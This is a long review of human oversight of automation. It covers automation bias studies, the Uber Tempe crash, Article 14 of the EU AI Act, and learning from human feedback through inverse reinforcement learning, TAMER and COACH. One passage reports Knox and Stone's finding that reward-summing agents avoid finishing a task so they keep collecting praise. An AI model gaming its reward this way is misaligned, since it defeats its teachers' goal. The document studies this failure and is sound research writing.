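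Knowledge fades in the same way, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

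Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes the decisions because it does so better and faster than a person, an operator who has to check them as they happen has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

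That claim is stronger than the evidence on watching supports, since Mackworth's servicemen still caught most of the signals after half an hour. It is more convincing about checking the computer's decisions, because an operator can still notice that a tank is overflowing, but not that the computer chose the second-best of a thousand settings.

Bainbridge also considered how the job affects the operator. Monitoring automation is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it offers little chance to gain the skills it requires. At one plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the argument. If the operators wanted to keep their skills, switching to manual was sensible, even though the designer didn't want them to.

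Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also argued that automatic controls should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. In her view, a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

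Other remedies created new difficulties. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Plants where operators rarely have to intervene may need to spend the most on this training. Written procedures cannot cover everything, and Bainbridge found it ironic that operators are trained to follow instructions and then expected to supply intelligence where the instructions fall short. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

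Computer help had mixed results in the studies Bainbridge reviewed. A. R. Ephrath and L. R. Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer advice made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

The 1961 table that Bekey reproduced assigned each task to the person or the machine, whichever did it better. Bainbridge objected that such lists ignore how to keep the person able to do their share. The objection also applies to the optimal control model, which assumes that the operator knows the machine perfectly. Operators gain and keep that knowledge through practice, which automation removes.

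### Local rationality

By the 1990s, some researchers doubted that "error" was a useful explanation. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago, proposed that investigators start from what an operator knew and wanted. They combined the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals with limits taken from Simon. People notice only some of the data, know only some of what is relevant, and recall only part of that in a given situation, and their goals may conflict. An action can therefore be rational from the operator's point of view and still be wrong. Woods and Cook called this local rationality.

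Researchers had good reason to distrust judgements made after the event. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how an event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not been told, even when warned about the effect. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of identical care with different outcomes. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient did badly and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Dekker (2002) offered investigators a method for avoiding this bias by reconstructing how people's actions made sense at the time. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Local Rationality* now recommends much the same approach for investigating incidents.

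But these experiments show only that judges exaggerate what people could have known. Someone could still have known better, and the engineer who wrote to his colleagues after the Davis-Besse incident did see the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island.

Some wordings of the principle are easier to test than others. *Principle 2. Local Rationality*, guidance from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, says that "in most cases" people would not have done something that made no sense to them. A stricter version, posted in the pilots' forum thread *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report*, says that what people do makes sense to them because "it has to, otherwise they would not do it".

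The strict version cannot be tested if investigators infer what operators believed from what they did. They would conclude that an operator who cut the cooling thought the system was too full, and that one who left it on thought it was losing water. Similarly, engineers could show that almost any operator was optimal by changing the cost function after seeing the results. The strict version also fails for slips, because someone who turns the wrong switch by accident does not think that doing so makes sense. Applying the principle to the person's intention instead would leave the error unexplained.

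The weaker version can be tested if investigators find out what the operators believed and wanted without relying on the action they are trying to explain. At Three Mile Island, they could look at the operators' training, which warned against a full pressuriser, and the gauge, which showed it filling. Anyone who had put these two facts together in 1978 could have predicted that a crew would cut the cooling. Woods and Cook claim only this kind of foresight, saying that researchers can often predict what kinds of errors people will make but are very poor at predicting when or how many. Designers can redesign a display if they know the kind of error, but THERP also requires the number of errors.

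The supervisor who arrived later and had the backup valve closed is a harder case, because he looked at the same control room and came to a different conclusion. A supporter of local rationality can plausibly say that he had not spent two hours committed to another explanation. Researchers could test this by bringing fresh operators into simulated accidents halfway through and seeing whether they find the fault more often than the original crew. Without such a test, a supporter can use "focus of attention" to explain any difference between two people after the event.

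Even when it is testable, local rationality does not support the rational-human model. The crew could see that the pressure was low and had readings showing a hot pipe, and closing the backup valve had little downside. An ideal operator with the same information would probably have tried it early. The crew's actions made sense, but they were not the best available, even given what the crew knew. Local rationality is closer to satisficing, because it requires only that an explanation or plan seem good enough to the person at the time.

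Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, a summary for practitioners, goes further and drops the idea that there is a correct decision. That may help an investigator listen to a witness without judging, but a designer can't work that way. The core needed water whatever the operators believed, and a designer has to know that before deciding what the panel should show. The principle is more useful to designers before an accident, when they can ask what a trained operator would conclude if a particular display were wrong. If the relief valve's light was wrong, the operator would conclude that the valve had closed.

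## People who monitor automation, from the 1990s to the law of 2026

When Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people would monitor automation poorly, she relied largely on research into other tasks, such as Mackworth's clock test. In the 1990s psychologists tested the warning directly by giving people an automated aid that sometimes failed and counting how often they noticed. The European Union's AI Act now names one of the tendencies they found, automation bias.

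### Misuse and disuse

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, of the engineering company Honeywell, supplied the usual vocabulary in a 1997 paper. "Use" is switching automation on or off by choice. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, so that a person fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting it or using it too little, which they thought false alarms commonly caused. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect people's performance. It leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain, as Bainbridge had complained, and can encourage both misuse and disuse.

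Misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) are judgements as well as descriptions, because both terms imply a right amount of reliance. An operator who ignores an alarm that is nearly always wrong may be relying on it the right amount.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine was meant to detect malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were noticing far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine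 varied in reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but looked elsewhere when they had other work to do. That could be a sensible way to spend limited attention. But some of the people with an unchanging routine had one that was steadily poor, and an ideal monitor would have watched it closely.

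Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues asked whether people with an aid miss things they would have noticed without it. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

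*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

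| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The third figure for students without the aid comes from subtracting the other two from their total. In the second row, any response counted as correct.)

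Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the findings should set off alarm bells about modern cockpits. They gained about 11 events from the aid and lost about 6, so it did more harm than good only if an error made when it failed was more than 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Real aids should also fail less often. If this one had failed once in 1,000 events, and people had behaved the same way, an error made when it failed would have had to be about 250 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. Shutting down the wrong engine could easily be that much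 worse than missing a radio call.

The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons while the co-pilot watched the same displays and did multiplication problems. The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students during training that they must check. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but students missed as many unannounced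 events as before.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts as well as laboratory students make these errors, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

### Whether the monitors were complacent

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki thought researchers were too quick to blame monitors for apparent complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their 2000 argument that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They held that a monitor is complacent only if he looks less often than an ideal monitor would.

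By this definition, a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an ideal monitor with several things to watch also misses events between looks. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who looked at it every 25 seconds would catch only 40 per cent of these events. Whether 25 seconds is too long depends on what else needs watching and how serious each miss is, as in Sheridan's calculation of the best interval between looks.

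*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to results from an earlier experiment. The model assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention and found the one with the lowest cost. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Moray and Inagaki were therefore partly right about these people, although the people's monitoring still fell short of the ideal. Surprisingly, the model also implied that the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, though a different cost function might have given a different result.

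Airline pilots provide some support from outside the laboratory. *Vigilance impossible* reports that pilots observed in the cockpit did not get worse at monitoring as a watch went on, unlike people in laboratory studies of vigilance. They missed things after interruptions, and their minds wandered when nothing interrupted them. They often saved mind wandering for moments when it would do little harm, as someone managing their attention sensibly might. But when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway, and they missed things.

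The defence works less well for commission errors. The aid named the event the student was supposed to respond to, so a glance at the gauge or map would usually have exposed a wrong instruction. The students believed nearly one instruction in five was wrong. An ideal monitor with that belief would have checked, unless mistakes had no consequences. In the experiment the consequences were very minor, since the students took part for course credit and no real aircraft could crash.

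Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not deal with all the causes. The alarm itself can be one of the remaining causes.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks of a machine. An alarm catches 99 per cent of faults, but also goes off in 2 per cent of the checks when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off falsely in 2 per cent of the other 99,900 checks, or 1,998 times. So

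chance that an alarm is real = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,998) = 0.047

Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real, even though the alarm's accuracy sounds impressive. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to designers who overlook how rare the fault is when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

Now suppose that stopping work to respond immediately costs €100. If the operator finishes the current job first, a real fault does an extra €1,000 of damage. The expected cost of waiting is then €47, so the operator should finish the job. On a machine where the delay would do €10,000 of extra damage, the expected cost of waiting is €472, and the operator should respond at once. An operator who has learned to wait on the first machine may wrongly wait on the second.

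The alarm is more reliable when it is silent than when it sounds. In 100,000 checks it stays silent about 97,900 times and misses only one fault. An operator who stops looking at the machine between alarms therefore takes little risk as long as the alarm works, though a broken alarm is also silent. So an operator can have good reason both to respond slowly when the alarm sounds and to look elsewhere when it doesn't. Similar arithmetic applies when people approve the actions of AI agents and nearly every request is harmless.

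A less sensitive alarm can be safer. If the designer cuts false alarms to 0.1 per cent of checks, and the alarm then catches only 90 per cent of faults, 47 per cent of alarms are real. An operator who responds promptly to every alarm deals with 90 faults out of 100. With the original alarm, an operator who responds promptly to half would deal with about 50. The designer can find the better setting only by predicting how the operator will respond. If the designer assumed that the operator always responds promptly, the original alarm would look better.

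### The safety driver in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over by steering, braking or pressing a button if the automatic system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the agency's finding that the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system kept changing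 its classification of her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently, so they had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, which left almost no time to brake. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving, so the safety driver was the last safeguard against a crash.

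She was looking down, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so changing drivers every half hour would not have prevented the crash. Even by Moray and Inagaki's standard she was complacent, because she had no other task that justified looking away for so long.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and lacking adequate measures against complacency. Fortune reports that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the unit had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

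Judging by Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, a second person might not have noticed Herzberg either. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the video, and the experiment did not test that kind of check. Uber also revised its software, a remedy that did not depend on anyone's attention, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the car hit her.

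Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

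Naming the problem in law is an advance on assuming a perfect supervisor. But making people aware of it is a modest remedy, and in Skitka's second experiment it reduced only commission errors. A stop button also has limits, as the Tempe crash showed, because it works only if the person is watching and has time to press it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's crews, by contrast, the two people shared one display and one set of instructions from the aid. If two officials both see the computer's match before they look at the photographs, their errors are likely to be dependent, as THERP's formulas describe. A second official who judges the photographs without knowing the computer's answer would be a better check.

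The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives regulators and developers time to find out which kinds of oversight work. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch.

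### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required that the official's involvement be meaningful.

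Green first argued that people cannot do what these policies require. The evidence suggested that officials often fail to spot an algorithm's errors, and may overrule it when it is right. He then argued that requiring oversight that does not work gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too dangerous, and lets the agencies and companies responsible blame the official at the end of the process. The outcome of the Tempe case, though it involved a private company, shows how that can happen.

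Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice.

A supporter of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 is only one of its protections. Other articles set requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, so a developer cannot simply add an overseer to a bad system. This addresses part of the second claim, but not the concern about blame. The first claim depends on evidence, and "cannot" is too strong if some overseers do catch errors in some arrangements.

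### Recent tests of human overseers

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

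Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people favoured that race too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

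The applicants' qualifications were comparable, which makes the result harder to interpret. If two applicants are equally good, accepting the computer's suggestion is a reasonable way to choose between them, and no single choice is clearly wrong. The discrimination appears only when someone counts many choices, so an overseer who sees one case at a time may be unable to detect it, even with perfect attention. A regular report on who was hired would be a better check than a warning about automation bias.

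Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had completed training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. The study was small, and every doctor received advice, so it cannot show how well they would have done alone.

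People sometimes make better decisions than the machine. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court, where a judge deciding on bail received a computer's risk assessment in some cases but not in others. The assessments did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, which, with or without them, were generally better than the computer's recommendations alone would have been. This suggests that replacing the judge with the software would have been a mistake, and that the software may not have been worth buying. Because the trial involved only one judge, it is weak evidence about others.

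A large Swedish trial of breast screening is the best evidence for combining people and AI. The software rated each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, two read those with the highest risk, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported results for about 106,000 women in 2025. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The proportion of false positives was nearly the same. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was also no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

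The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software worked together, not how often a radiologist caught the software's mistakes. Still, its designers had the radiologists keep reading scans rather than watch the software for failures. The software directed more of their attention to the scans most likely to need it, as Baron and Kleinman's ideal operator would.

Radiologists who work this way also keep practising, whereas other doctors may lose skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain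 some of the fall. If lost skill explains the rest, these doctors resemble Bainbridge's plant operators, whose manual skills declined without practice.

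## People as teachers of learning machines, 2000 to 2017

A safety driver or a radiologist checks a machine whose goal engineers have already set. From about 2000, machine-learning researchers also had people show or tell a machine what its goal should be. The machine needed a rule for inferring what a person wanted from what the person did, and researchers took that rule from the rational-human model. They assumed that people choose the best means to their goals, as engineers had done when predicting how a pilot with a known goal would move the stick, but they used the assumption to infer the goal itself.

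### From behaviour back to the goal

Optimal control calculates the best way to behave under a given cost function. Inverse optimal control, which McRuer and colleagues had tried on pilots, looks for a cost function that would make a given behaviour the best.

The task of keeping a needle at the centre of a dial shows how the method works. In the optimal control model, the operator balances the squared error against g times the squared speed of the stick. If an ideal operator corrects by G millimetres per second for each millimetre of error, then

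g = 1 ÷ (4 × G⁴)

A correction of 6.2 gives g = 0.00017, the value Kleinman and his colleagues used. If a tired operator corrects half as strongly, the formula gives g = 0.0027, sixteen times as much. An observer who trusts the formula will conclude that the operator strongly dislikes moving the stick quickly.

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a version of the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's policy, assumes it is optimal, and solves for the reward function.

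A cyclist can ride to work by a main road in 15 minutes or along a canal in 20, and always takes the canal. If each minute of riding lowers the cyclist's reward by one unit and the canal's scenery adds c units, this choice is optimal whenever c is at least 5, so c could be 6 or 600. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell worked out the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They suggested picking one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. This gives a definite answer, but people's real goals may not have this property.

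The cyclist's goal is still more useful to a machine than a record of the cyclist's turns. If the canal path floods, copying the turns would take the machine into the water, but it could use the goal to plan another route.

A learner doesn't always need to know the expert's true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of things an observer can count, such as minutes on the road and near misses. A learner that matches the expert's average on each of them earns the same total reward whatever the weights are. This is a good answer to the problem of too many possible rewards, as long as the learner works in the expert's conditions and only has to be as good as the expert.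 If the expert is careless, the learner will have just as many near misses on average.

Assuming optimality also rules out lapses. If the cyclist absent-mindedly takes the main road just once, c must be both at least 5 and at most 5, which would mean the cyclist is indifferent between the routes.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

Researchers dealt with lapses by assuming that people usually choose well, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the Boltzmann-rational model,

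probability of an option = exp(b × its value) ÷ sum of exp(b × value) over all the options

The number b measures how rational the person is. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and when b is large the person almost always picks the best option. The model is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied the model to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007.

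When two options have values of 1 and 0, the chance of choosing the better one at b = 1 is 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1), or 73 per cent. At b = 3, it is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 1), or 95 per cent.

A cyclist who takes the canal on nine days out of ten no longer causes a contradiction. The odds are 9 to 1, so b × (c − 5) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.2. The scenery is worth 7.2 units if b is 1, but only 5.7 if b is 3. The observer can't tell a fairly careless cyclist who loves the canal from a careful one who slightly prefers it, unless the routes change. If a diversion adds a minute to the canal route and the cyclist then takes it on 77 per cent of days, b is about 1.

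This model treats all error as random noise. The better option is always the more likely choice, so no value of b can represent a cyclist who avoids the main road because she wrongly believes it takes half an hour. The model also makes serious errors extremely rare. At b = 1, a person choosing between options ten units apart picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. That may suit deliberate decisions, but an operator whose hand slips 3 times in 1,000 does not slip less often when the valve is important.

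The prediction also depends on how many options the engineer lists, which is hard to defend. Suppose the canal has a path on each bank and the two are equally pleasant. If the engineer lists them as separate options, the predicted share of canal days rises from 90 to 95 per cent, even though the second path gives the cyclist no real benefit.

### Teachers who correct what they see

People who know that a machine is learning from them behave differently from people who aren't trying to teach, such as a cyclist riding to work. In the early 2000s, computer scientists began to study how their behaviour differs.

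Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University built Crayons, the program in which users paint on photographs to mark foreground and background. They presented it as an example of a new way of working in *Interactive machine learning* (2003). (An earlier paper, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), had used the term for letting users build a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, themselves.)

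Fails and Olsen's *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, also from 2003, describes a user teaching Crayons to find hands. After a few strokes of paint, the program labelled too much of the picture as background. The user painted over the skin it had missed, and the retrained program then mistook some background for skin. Another round of painting corrected most of these errors. The program had to retrain within one to three seconds, because a longer wait would have broken the cycle of painting, viewing and correcting.

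Twenty pictures of the size Fails and Olsen used contain about 1.5 million pixels. Users typically labelled around 100,000 of them, because they painted only where the program needed correcting, so their labels were not a fair sample. If hands fill a tenth of the pictures but half of the paint is on hands, an algorithm that assumes the labels are typical will greatly overestimate how common skin is. The fault lies in treating the strokes as a random selection. The user has made no random or systematic error, since each stroke marks a place where the program is wrong. Fails and Olsen relied on quick correction rather than on good predictions about new pictures, which works if the user is there to see the mistakes.

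Teaching can also change what the teacher wants. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a system by Rebecca Fiebrink and colleagues that lets musicians turn gestures into sounds. Students learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could do. While training it to recognise her gestures, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that stays fixed while the machine learns, but some of these students settled on their goals only after seeing what the machine had learned.

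### Praise and guidance in a simulated kitchen

In many early systems, people taught reinforcement-learning agents by supplying the reward, which designers treated like any other reward from the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people use the reward signal that way.

In one experiment, 18 people tried to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. People could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could drag the mouse up or down at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, though the learning program ignored this. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how well Sophie baked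 alone afterwards.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. No past action could have earned that reward, so these people were apparently telling Sophie what to pick up next, and several said so in interviews. But the program credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. If she had just put down the eggs, a reward meant for the bowl made her more likely to do it again.

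This was useful information that the program misinterpreted. Amershi and colleagues report that the agent learned significantly better after Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance. The improvement supports this reading, because people would have had little guidance to give if their rewards for empty bowls had been random slips.

People also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8 per cent of their messages were positive. Most people already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly, so her progress does not explain the imbalance. Some thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have given up on punishment because she didn't visibly react to it.

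Extra praise biases a program that adds up rewards, though encouragement is sensible with a child. In Sophie's program, a reward one step later counted for three quarters as much, so praise of 0.4 at every step, for ever, was worth 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 1.6. A single reward of 1 for a finished cake, after which the lesson ended, was worth less. An agent that learned this would get more reward by never finishing the cake. This mostly did not happen with Sophie, since 17 of the 18 people succeeded in teaching the task, but in 2012 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone showed that many agents of this type do avoid the goal.

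The teachers also learned. People gave more feedback over the first three quarters of a session as they saw that it worked, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline over the session. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. Both changes were reasonable responses to the evidence, and a model with a fixed amount of noise cannot represent either.

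### TAMER, COACH and the teacher's moving standard

Knox and Stone's finding helped to justify agents that pursue only immediate feedback, which were already popular. They had introduced one such method, TAMER, in 2009. TAMER treats a person's feedback as a judgement of the agent's recent action. The agent learns to predict the feedback each action would get, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future praise, so the prospect of more praise doesn't lead it to prolong the lesson.

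TAMER also allows for people's slow reactions. Their feedback arrives about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, and a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds has made between 6 and 24 more by then. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the person meant. Ignoring the delay would introduce a bias, because it always shifts the credit in the same direction, but designers can measure it and correct for it, much as engineers did with the pilot's delay.

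But TAMER still assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing some green ones. The researchers told the workers how good their dog already was, and had programmed all its movements in advance. Each dog went through the course three times, and on the last run every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Workers gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50.

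| How the dog behaved on the first two runs | Mean feedback on the first step of the last run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the same long route as on the last run | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the dog's step when it improved on its earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. A program designed as if people's opinion of the step were fixed would treat this feedback as inconsistent. More data would not help, because the average feedback would also shift with the dog's history.

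MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback follows what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage, which is

value of the action − average value of what the learner now does

Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the long route 5 and the best route 8. For a dog that usually crosses the green squares, the long route has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3. For a dog that usually takes the best route, the advantage is 5 − 8 = −3, even though the teacher's goal and opinion of the route are the same. Animal trainers similarly reward an animal for part of a trick at first, and later only for the whole trick.

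MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback. When a teacher stops praising something the learner now does reliably, COACH does not change the behaviour. TAMER can rate the action lower as the praise declines, and MacGlashan and colleagues give an example in which this makes a robot unlearn what its trainer wanted. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

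The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner, but weaker evidence for the advantage formula. A dog that took the long route every time had neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage on the last run was zero. But its trainers gave it the lowest average score, although the difference between its score and that of the dogs that had been good was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve after two lessons.

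Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn a worse policy than necessary whether the teacher's feedback expresses the advantage, the reward or simply the right action. They proved that a modified version converges under each of these kinds of feedback, as long as the teacher sticks to one. This approach is more cautious than assuming a single theory of how people teach.

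### People who dislike being label oracles

Active learning saves effort by letting the program choose which examples a person should label, usually those it would label with the least confidence. Theorists call the person an oracle, who answers any question. Amershi and colleagues argue that people don't like this role. In a 2010 study by Maya Cakmak and colleagues, people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the questions, but people found the constant questions annoying. Some said they lost track of what they were teaching, or that they "turn their brain off".

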